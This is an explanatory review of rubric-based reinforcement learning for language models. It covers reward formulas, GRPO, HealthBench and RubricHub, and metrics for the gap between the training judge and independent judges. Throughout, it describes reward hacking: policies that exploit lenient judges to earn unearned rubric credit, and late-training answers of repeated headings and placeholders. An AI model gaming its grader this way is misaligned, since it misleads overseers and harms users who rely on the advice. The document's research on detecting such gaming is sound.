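# Rubric rewards for language models and how they diverge from independent judges

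## Rubrics as rewards, and why the score is only a proxy

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. A second model, the judge, checks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a short program combines the verdicts into a single number, the reward. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely. The method spread in 2025, and by 2026 at least two research groups had reported that the reward kept rising while judges not used in training rated the answers no better, or worse.

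Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer the policy, the model being trained, produces. In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute because a script can compare the final number with the known solution or run the code against a set of tests. A script can't check medical advice this way. Two good replies to a parent whose baby has a fever may have hardly a sentence in common, and a long, accurate reply can still fail because it never mentions when to go to hospital.

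An older way to fill the gap is a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to overfit to length, formatting and annotators' biases, and that they need many comparisons. Asking a judge model for one overall mark is simpler, but it leaves the standards behind the mark unstated. A rubric writes those standards down as separate, checkable items. Automatic checking in mathematics is then a special case, a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the known solution.

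### One prompt through the loop

HealthBench, a test of medical conversation that OpenAI released in 2025, includes a message from a clinician whose patient has haemophilia. The patient has had a large bleed into a joint, replacement of the missing clotting factor has not stopped it, and blood pressure is still falling. The clinician is not sure what to do. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show four criteria for this message:

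- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to direct the user to call emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
- recommends factor replacement with a specific dose (+8)

They also show an answer from DR. INFO, their own company's clinical assistant. It recommended fluids and further factor replacement but did not give a dose or tell the clinician to call anyone, so the verdicts were no, yes, yes, no. The yes on the second criterion counts against the answer because that criterion describes a fault.

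HealthBench is a test, but the same arithmetic serves for training, with the training judge supplying the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard reward as a normalised weighted sum:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Negative criteria enter only the numerator, so a fault subtracts points when present but adds none when absent. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights makes 1 the highest possible reward on every prompt, regardless of the rubric's length, and the clip raises negative values to 0. For the haemophilia answer, the points come to 7 − 10 = −3, the positive weights total 25, and the result of −0.12 becomes 0.

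Other versions give credit for an avoided fault instead of deducting points for a committed one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the absolute weight of every negative criterion that does not hold, and divide by the sum of all absolute weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i s_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|(1-s_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The haemophilia answer then earns 7/35, or 0.2. Gunjal and colleagues achieve much the same thing by phrasing faults as virtues ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that satisfying the item adds to the score. On any one prompt, each version of the score is the raw points total, shifted and rescaled, so without clipping they all rank answers identically. With clipping, an answer at −3 points and an answer at −10 earn the same reward, so training does not favour the better one.

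These are all forms of explicit aggregation, in which the judge decides on each criterion separately and a fixed formula adds up the results. Under implicit aggregation, the judge weighs the criteria against each other itself. It receives the prompt, the answer and the whole list with its importance labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. Mahmoud and colleagues use explicit aggregation even though they put every criterion into a single call, because the judge returns a separate explanation and true-or-false verdict for each criterion and the formula adds up the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to inspect but sometimes brittle, and got their best results with implicit aggregation.

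### From rewards to a changed model

A reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematical reasoning, deals with this by comparing answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, the judge scores all of them, and each answer $i$ receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

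An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, to avoid dividing by almost zero when a group's rewards are nearly equal.

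Suppose the policy writes four answers to the haemophilia message. The first row below is DR. INFO's answer and the other three are hypothetical.

| Answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids, no dose, no call for help | −3 | 0 | −1.19 |
| Fluids and a specific dose, no call for help | 5 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Call for help first, fluids, no dose | 17 | 0.68 | +0.53 |
| Call for help first, fluids and a specific dose | 25 | 1.00 | +1.35 |

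The average is 0.47 and the standard deviation 0.39, so the update favours the two answers that open with a call for help, as intended. But every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a needless paragraph in the best answer would also become more likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a second side effect, described in the textbook, of giving extra weight to prompts whose rewards hardly vary. Suppose three answers receive a reward of 0.60 and a fourth receives 0.64 because it met one more criterion, worth 1 point out of 25. The fourth answer's advantage is 1.73, more than the complete answer in the table receives. The advantage would be the same if the judge had marked that criterion as met by mistake. Some variants of GRPO skip the division for this reason, but this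 weakens the signal from hard prompts that only a few answers get right.

Real training runs use groups of more than four answers. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 8, and both trained for 300 steps.

### HealthBench and RubricHub

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation, written by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly when the benchmark was released, often scoring near zero.

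Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but a small set, the physician-consensus criteria, recurs across many, and 3,671 conversations have at least one positive criterion from this set. A typical one requires the answer to give an emergency referral early and clearly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps these criteria out of training and uses them to test whether an answer gets the decision right for the user, separately from how much of the conversation's own rubric it covers.

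Physicians can disagree about whether an answer meets HealthBench's "consensus" criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers met the 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Little of this was because some physicians were stricter than others. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and most of the rest was particular to the case. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that grades HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. A model judge that disagrees with one physician may well agree with another, so its score is best read as an average over many cases.

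Physicians are slow and expensive, and training needs far more than 5,000 rubrics. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides about 110,000 questions with machine-written rubrics. Medicine and science make up 27.1% each, and the rest covers instruction following, writing and chat. A model first drafts criteria from the question and a sample answer, so that they fit the kind of answer the question gets. A second step merges drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and removes duplicates. Then a model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds harder criteria based on what makes them exceptional rather than just excellent. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, scores only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, which leaves room for a policy to improve.

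Longer and harder rubrics produced higher scores. With the same medical questions and the same 14-billion-parameter starting model, Li and colleagues reached 62.1 on HealthBench using rubrics from their own procedure, against 47.7 using the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues had released. Their best 14-billion-parameter model, trained first on selected high-scoring answers and then with reinforcement learning, reached 69.3. They compared this with a published score of 67.2 for GPT-5. The result is impressive but calls for some caution, because HealthBench is itself a rubric test and a model trained to satisfy thirty criteria per question is well prepared for that format. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both train on RubricHub's medical rubrics, so their findings are directly relevant to the data behind these scores.

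### What Rubrics as Rewards claimed

The case for the method rests largely on experiments that Gunjal and colleagues published in July 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, both working from reference answers. The rubrics were short, with 7.5 criteria on average. One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The two most heavily weighted criteria in its rubric require the correct formula and a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. Criteria with less weight cover the steps of the calculation and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit.

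The headline figures are relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are gains for the implicit form of the rubric reward over Direct-Likert, a baseline in which the judge sees only the prompt and the answer and gives a rating from 1 to 10. The gains over Reference-Likert, a second baseline that also shows the judge a reference answer, were small but consistent. A policy trained on the same four generic criteria for every prompt did worse than one trained on prompt-specific rubrics. The comparison also included the untrained model and its instruction-tuned version.

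A separate experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps show how much of the advantage comes from the rubric itself. They trained on HealthBench's own prompts and tested on 1,000 held-out prompts. The plain rating produced a score of 23.9%, the rating with a reference answer 31.7%, and machine-written rubrics derived from reference answers 35.9%. Human-written rubrics did about as well, at 34.8%. Giving the judge a reference answer therefore closes roughly two thirds of the gap between the plain rating and the best rubric. Rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0%, barely above the rating with one. Much of the benefit seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, with a smaller further gain from breaking it into criteria.

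In another comparison on the same 1,000 prompts, policies scored 37.2% both with and without negative criteria, which penalise faults. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at anticipating which mistakes matter, and so list faults too vague to penalise much.

GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards during training and also graded the finished policies on HealthBench, so any quirk in its grading that a policy had learned to exploit would count as improvement in the final score. The Direct-Likert policy was also trained against GPT-4o-mini, which makes the comparison fairer, but only the rubric policies were trained on the kind of grading that HealthBench uses. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it mostly avoids this problem because multiple-choice questions have correct answers.

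Gunjal and colleagues also took about 3,000 clinician-approved answers from HealthBench, had a model write a deliberately worse version of each, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. With a rubric, judges of every size picked the better answer more often, and small judges improved most. This is good evidence that rubrics help a judge notice a missing warning or a wrong fact. It doesn't show how well the same judge would score answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to raise that judge's scores.

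### The proxy problem

A high rubric reward means that one judge credited an answer with most of the items on one list. The reward uses the list as a substitute for everything that makes an answer good, and the judge's verdict as a substitute for whether the answer really meets each item. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the rubric reward as a proxy objective. What can go wrong with a proxy is usually called reward hacking.

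The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

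Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is a step back. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the clean rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy counts each as 1. The proxy therefore scores the attic and bedroom together higher than the kitchen alone (2 against 1), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth 2, the simplified proxy would be safe. Leaving rooms out of the proxy can also be harmless, but only if all the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that remains. A rubric reward is a sum of the same form, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage it finds in medical training to this trading of points.

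The general case is worse than the robot example suggests. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some probability), a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks policies just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. But a language model in training moves through a continuous range of policies, so the finite result gives little assurance that its proxy is unhackable.

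The theorem, however, concerns what is possible and makes no assumption about the path that training takes. Skalse and colleagues concede that this makes their definition conservative, because a hackable proxy may do no harm if optimisation stays limited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which is based on the end point of optimisation. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Studies of rubric training tend to use "reward hacking" more loosely, for a run in which the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls.

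In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before that happens. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard and called its score gold. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

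In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell while the proxy score continued upwards. The curves follow simple formulas in $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from where it started:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave better gold scores. A penalty on divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Using a 6-billion-parameter policy instead of the 1.2-billion-parameter one barely moved the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*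 (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that optimise directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues used a model as their gold standard and trained their proxies on its labels. A rubric judge is usually a general-purpose model that reads written criteria and is not fitted to a gold standard, so their 2022 curves cannot predict where a rubric run will peak, or whether it will peak at all. Finding out requires a judge from outside the training loop. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models this way and found that a weak training judge's reward kept rising after the stronger models' score had levelled off. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, HealthBench rubric scores rose while scores on the physician-consensus criteria fell below those of the untrained model.

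## How the gap between the rubric score and an independent judge is measured

A rubric reward can rise because the policy writes better answers or because it has learned which flaws its judge misses, and the reward alone can't distinguish these cases. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an argument that amounts to comparing two hypothetical training runs. In one, every answer deserves the score it receives, while in the other every answer deserves, say, 0.2 less. Both runs can produce exactly the same scores, so a test that uses only the scores must give the same result for both and be wrong about one of them. Clipping the scores, rescaling them or taking medians doesn't help, because the result still depends only on those scores.

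A second score for the same answers can supply the missing information, as long as the inflation affects the two scores differently. The proof covers only detectors that see scores, so it doesn't rule out using other evidence, such as the probabilities the policy assigns to its own text or a person's reading of the answers.

### Two comparisons

Either the training judge's verdicts or the rubric itself can be at fault, and Mahmoud and colleagues use a separate comparison to test each.

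A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checks the training judge for errors by grading the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel and the training judge receive identical grading instructions, and the same weights apply to their verdicts, so any difference in score has to come from how the models evaluate the answers.

Keeping the instructions identical matters because the format alone can change the result. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people marked as faithful or unfaithful to their source texts. When an answer had to meet all ten checks on a list, 41.2% of the faithful answers passed. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% passed.

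To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues ask the same three models to compare the trained policy's answer with the untrained model's answer without the rubric. If the panel prefers the trained policy when it applies the rubric and the untrained model when it doesn't, the training judge cannot have caused the disagreement, because it took no part in either verdict. The rubric must reward something the panel does not otherwise favor, or omit something it does. Mahmoud and colleagues found both kinds of divergence.

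*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines the rubric by keeping the judge the same and changing the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which isn't used in training, scores each answer on the conversation's own HealthBench rubric and again on the held-out physician-consensus criteria. Because the same judge gives both scores, its general strictness can't easily explain why one rises and the other falls.

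A better judge may not fix the larger problem, which is flawed checks in the rubric. Asgari and colleagues had models grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. They had planted every flaw themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. Hand-written checks passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports, while model-written checks passed 2% to 8%, mostly because they required content that was not part of the task. Swapping one judge model for another changed these figures by a few points. However, all three judges were Claude models, so the experiment shows little about judges from different developers.

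A judge without a rubric still applies standards, some of which come from its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues ask for ratings from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, followed by an overall rating. They also instruct the judge to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. This is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training tends to produce, so part of the verdict may come from the prompt.

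A judge without a rubric can also fail to notice what is missing. In the security task, with no rubric, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that left out one of the planted findings, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. A rubric-free judge may therefore give a trained policy too little credit for including things that the untrained model omitted.

### Gap, overclaim and exploitation rate

Suppose that every criterion $i$ has a positive weight $w_i$. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let $g_i$ record the independent judge's verdict in the same way. The proxy–judge gap is the difference between the two scores:

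$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An overclaim is credit that the training judge gives and the independent judge refuses. An underclaim is the reverse. As shares of the total weight, they are

$$\text{overclaim}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, t_i(1-g_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \text{underclaim}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(1-t_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

On any one criterion, $t_i - g_i$ equals 1 for an overclaim, −1 for an underclaim and 0 when the judges agree. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

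$$\text{gap} = \text{overclaim}_w - \text{underclaim}_w$$

A gap near zero can mean either that the judges agree or that the training judge is too generous on some criteria and too strict on others by about the same amount.

These measures describe all the credit an answer holds at one moment, including credit that the untrained model would have received anyway. The exploitation rate, which Mahmoud and colleagues introduced, looks only at what has changed. They grade the policy every 25 training steps. Let $n_i$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $i$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $u_i$ be 1 if all three members of the panel reject it now. Then

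$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, n_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i\, n_i}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. The rate is 0 when every new credit is accepted by at least one panel member, and 1 when the whole panel rejects every new credit.

Take a rubric with four criteria worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points:

| Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel, now |
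|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | credited | credited | all accept |
| 3 | not credited | not credited | all reject |
| 2 | not credited | credited | all reject |
| 1 | not credited | credited | all reject |

The training judge's score is (4 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.7 and the panel's is 4/10 = 0.4, so the gap is 0.3. The overclaimed criteria are worth 3 of the 10 points and there are no underclaims, which gives the same 0.3. Without weights, the overclaim fraction is 2 criteria out of 4, or 0.5. The new credits are the criteria worth 2 points and 1 point, and the panel rejects both, so the exploitation rate is 3/3 = 1.0.

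The numbers 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 are all measurements of the same answer. If the panel had instead accepted the criterion worth 3, the underclaim would be 0.3 and the gap would be zero, but the exploitation rate would still be 1.0. The exploitation rate can also be high when the gap is small. If the answer had gained only the criterion worth 1, the rate would still be 1.0, but the gap would be 0.1.

The exploitation rate compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, so a criterion that the judge credits, drops and credits again counts as new each time. The policy also writes fresh answers at each checkpoint, so some criteria will gain or lose credit by chance. A judge's ordinary mistakes can therefore produce a sizeable rate before the policy has learned to exploit anything, and the change in the rate over a run is more informative than its level. Mahmoud and colleagues plot the rate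 as a change from the first checkpoint.

### Denominators

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the overclaim fraction as the fraction of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. The paper's figures show that this is a share of all positive criteria. In a medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, both judges graded the answers from step 600 on all 7,608 positive criteria. The training judge accepted 87.7% and the stronger judge 48.7%, a difference of 39.0 points. Overclaims were 41.5% and underclaims 2.5%, also a difference of 39.0 points. The two differences match only if every figure is a share of all the positive criteria. As a share of the criteria that the training judge accepted, the same overclaims would be 47%.

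The identity fails when the gap and the overclaim fraction use different criteria or weights. Tian and colleagues report a gap of 0.2935 for their ordinary GRPO run and an overclaim fraction of 0.2464. With matching definitions, the gap could not exceed the overclaim fraction. But their score weights the criteria, includes negative ones and is clipped to between 0 and 1, whereas their overclaim fraction counts positive criteria equally. If the independent judge penalizes a dangerous recommendation worth −8 and the training judge doesn't, the gap widens but the overclaim fraction doesn't change.

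The overclaim fraction is computed for each answer and then averaged over answers. Pooling the criteria from all answers can give a different result. If one answer has two overclaims among 4 criteria and another has two among 20, the average of the fractions is 0.30, but the pooled fraction is 4/24, or about 0.17.

The reward formula of Mahmoud and colleagues counts an avoided fault as a positive item. This makes the identity hold for negative criteria again, but it also changes the scale. On HealthBench, their untrained model scores 0.212 when the divisor includes only positive weights and 0.474 when it also includes the absolute weights of the negative criteria. The larger divisor reduces one trained policy's gain from 9.6 points to 6.5 and shrinks the proxy–judge gap, even though the answers are the same.

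A gap measured in one paper doesn't transfer well to another, so comparisons within one set-up are much safer. Tian and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers to HealthBench Hard. Tian and colleagues' ordinary run ended with a gap of 29 points, measured at a single checkpoint, while Yang and colleagues' averaged 47 points late in training, over steps 400 to 600. Tian and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. It isn't clear which difference matters most.

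### Choosing the judges and the prompts

An independent judge from the same model family as the training judge is likely to share some of its habits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used ByteDance's Doubao-mini for the rewards, then graded the trained policies with a judge from the same family and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores on the physician-consensus criteria fell under both judges, but they fell less under the related one. For the same reason, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) re-scores its policies with two rubric-free judges from different families, one of them Mistral-7B.

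Mahmoud and colleagues' panel comes from three developers, but it isn't entirely separate from the training judges. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others, and both are OpenAI models, as is GPT-5.4 on the panel. The voting rule limits the harm because it requires unanimous rejection. If GPT-5.4 shares a training judge's leniency on some criterion, the measured exploitation rate will be too low.

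For the reference score, Mahmoud and colleagues use the panel's unanimous consensus as the verdict, which most naturally means that a criterion earns credit only if all three models accept it. Suppose one panel member had accepted the criterion worth 2 in the example above. The panel's score would still be 0.4 and the gap still 0.3, but the criterion would no longer count as exploited, so the exploitation rate would fall from 1.0 to 1/3. Split votes therefore make the gap look larger and the exploitation rate look lower.

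A majority vote avoids this asymmetry and leaves more data. Mahmoud and colleagues compared rubric-based and rubric-free preferences on 500 prompts. A majority rule gave a winner from both panels on 432 of them, while requiring all three judges to agree left 255. The main result was in the same direction under both rules, which is reassuring because the prompts on which everyone agrees may well be the easy ones.

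Held-out prompts guard against a different failure, in which a policy learns good answers to its training prompts but does no better elsewhere. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) grades unseen prompts during training and finds that their reward rises along with the training reward, which is evidence against memorisation. However, the same judge grades both sets. A trick that fools this judge on one prompt will probably fool it on the next, so both rewards would rise whether the policy was giving better answers or exploiting the judge. The paper acknowledges that it does not measure agreement with people or with other judges.

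Yang and colleagues changed both the prompts and the judge between training and testing. They trained on RubricHub and tested on two other benchmarks, HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for questions about research. Because RubricHub's science prompts draw on ResearchQA, they removed the overlapping prompts from ResearchQA's validation set, which left 368 of 703. The trends on the full set were the same but slightly weaker, as one would expect if some of the prompts had appeared in training.

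### Comparing answers and grading repeatedly

Rubric-free judges usually see two answers side by side without being told which model wrote each. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has two judges choose between the trained and untrained models' answers in this way. Model judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so Mahmoud and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the ratings. Even when the source is hidden, a judge's preference for long or short answers can still favour one model if the answers differ greatly in length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained policy's answers are four times as long as the untrained model's.

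A win rate measures how often one model's answers are better, but not by how much. A model that is slightly worse on every prompt loses every comparison, while one that is slightly better on half the prompts and dangerous on the other half wins half its comparisons. Ratings measure how large the difference is. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* uses only ratings. Its judges see one answer at a time, together with a reference answer, and rate it with a whole number from 1 to 10. They can check facts against the reference, which a judge comparing two answers may not have.

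A policy may improve for 200 steps and then get worse for 400, and a single grade at the end would show only the net result. Yang and colleagues therefore have both judges grade the policy every 20 steps. They use the better judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for these periodic tests because training against it would cost too much. Training needs a verdict on each of the 16 answers the policy writes for each prompt, and Sonnet costs $3 per million input tokens, compared with $0.15 for GPT-4o-mini.

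When a run is graded repeatedly, keeping the checkpoint with the best independent score is reasonable in practice, but it makes the independent judge part of the selection. The selected score will then be a little too high, as the highest of twenty noisy measurements usually is. Yang and colleagues report the peak separately and compare runs by their average score over steps 400 to 600.

Error bars also need careful reading, because they can leave out the variation between training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues had the computing budget for only one run per configuration. They computed their intervals by resampling the 300 test prompts, so the intervals show how much the result might change with other prompts, not with retraining. Yang and colleagues also have a single run for nearly every setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three random seeds for training, and the medical win rate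 varied between them by about 13 points according to one rubric-free judge and 2 according to the other, so a single run could have been quite misleading for the first judge.

### What a fixed bias can and cannot explain

The independent judge makes mistakes of its own. Yang and colleagues argue that their test for reward hacking survives some of them. Write $Q$ for the true quality of the policy's answers at some point in training. If the training judge always scores $a$ points too high and the independent judge always scores $b$ points too high, their scores are

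$$T = Q + a, \qquad G = Q + b$$

Both curves then follow $Q$, and the distance between them stays at $a - b$ throughout the run. A constant bias only shifts a whole curve up or down, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap and look for the point where the curves start to diverge.

Real judges are unlikely to be wrong by a constant number of points. A more realistic judge credits a share $\alpha$ of the criteria that an answer fails and refuses a share $\beta$ of those that it meets. Its expected score is

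$$S = \alpha(1-Q) + (1-\beta)Q = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,Q$$

As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, this score rises and falls with quality. But the slope is less than 1 for any judge that makes mistakes, so the gap between two judges with different error rates will widen or narrow as the policy changes. For example, if quality doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the score from a perfect training judge rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The score from an independent judge whose only error is to reject 40% of the criteria that an answer meets rises from 0.18 to 0.36. The gap doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 even though the policy's answers have improved.

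A widening gap is therefore weak evidence while both scores are still rising. It is much stronger evidence when the independent score falls, or stays flat for a long time, while the training judge's score climbs, because steady error rates don't produce that pattern.

The argument fails if a judge's errors change with the policy. This happens in reward hacking, where the training judge's errors grow as the policy learns to cause them. The independent judge's errors may grow too. If it penalizes long answers more than a physician would, its score can fall as the policy's answers lengthen, even if the advice is improving. A judge's average error can also change when its error rate on each criterion is steady, if the rates differ between criteria and training shifts the answers towards content that the judge tends to miss.

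*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares two judges' verdicts on physician-consensus criteria before and after training. The judge from the training judge's family passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in about a quarter of all verdicts before training and nearly half afterward. At least one of the two judges must have become less accurate as the policy changed. It was probably the related judge, because training had selected answers that judges of its kind score highly, and because GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a third family, also preferred the untrained model in medicine when it compared whole answers. A second judge doesn't always help, though. In science, the paper's two rubric-free judges came close to giving opposite verdicts.

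A judge's errors can also vary with the task. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests G-Eval, a general-purpose method for judging with a model, on simulated customer-service work. G-Eval wrongly passed 5.6% of the failed attempts at retail tasks and 43.8% of the failed attempts at airline tasks, which are harder. A judge with a more specific rubric did better on the airline tasks, and its advantage was largest for an agent that gave elaborate, confident accounts of its work. The airline figures are rough because there were only 16 failed attempts, but they suggest that a judge's accuracy on one model's output does not reliably predict its accuracy on another's. The same may apply within a single training run, since a policy late in training is in many ways a different model from the one it started as.

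Yang and colleagues accept that diverging curves cannot rule out a change in the stronger judge. They looked for other evidence and found that the late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. A change in how the judge scores seems unlikely to be the main reason such answers scored low.

### Testing the judges

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate training judges with the majority vote of their panel. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from RubricHub, and each candidate graded the answers against the rubrics. All figures are percentages:

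| Candidate judge | Agrees: medical | Agrees: science | False positives: medical | False positives: science | False negatives: medical | False negatives: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
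| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The three figures for each subject add up to 100, apart from rounding, so the false positives are a share of all criteria. This makes them the same as the unweighted overclaim fraction, and the false negatives are the underclaims. Textbooks usually define the false-positive rate as a share of only the criteria that the answer fails, which would make the numbers higher.

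Errors are more often lenient than strict in every row, and the imbalance is largest in the last row, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. It rarely rejects a criterion that the panel accepts, but for about a third of all criteria it gives credit where the panel does not. A smaller judge is not always much worse, since GPT-OSS-20B nearly matches a model six times as large. Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as their weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as their strong one, and note that cheap, weak judges remain common in practice.

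A false-positive figure of 10.3% is more serious than it may sound, because the untrained model fails most of these criteria. Its medical answers earn a panel score of about 0.25. If the panel accepts roughly a quarter of the criteria, then GPT-4o-mini credits about 28%, and more than a third of its credits are overclaims. This estimate is only approximate because it mixes weighted and unweighted figures, but it fits well with the 39% exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues found at the first checkpoint of the medical run with this judge.

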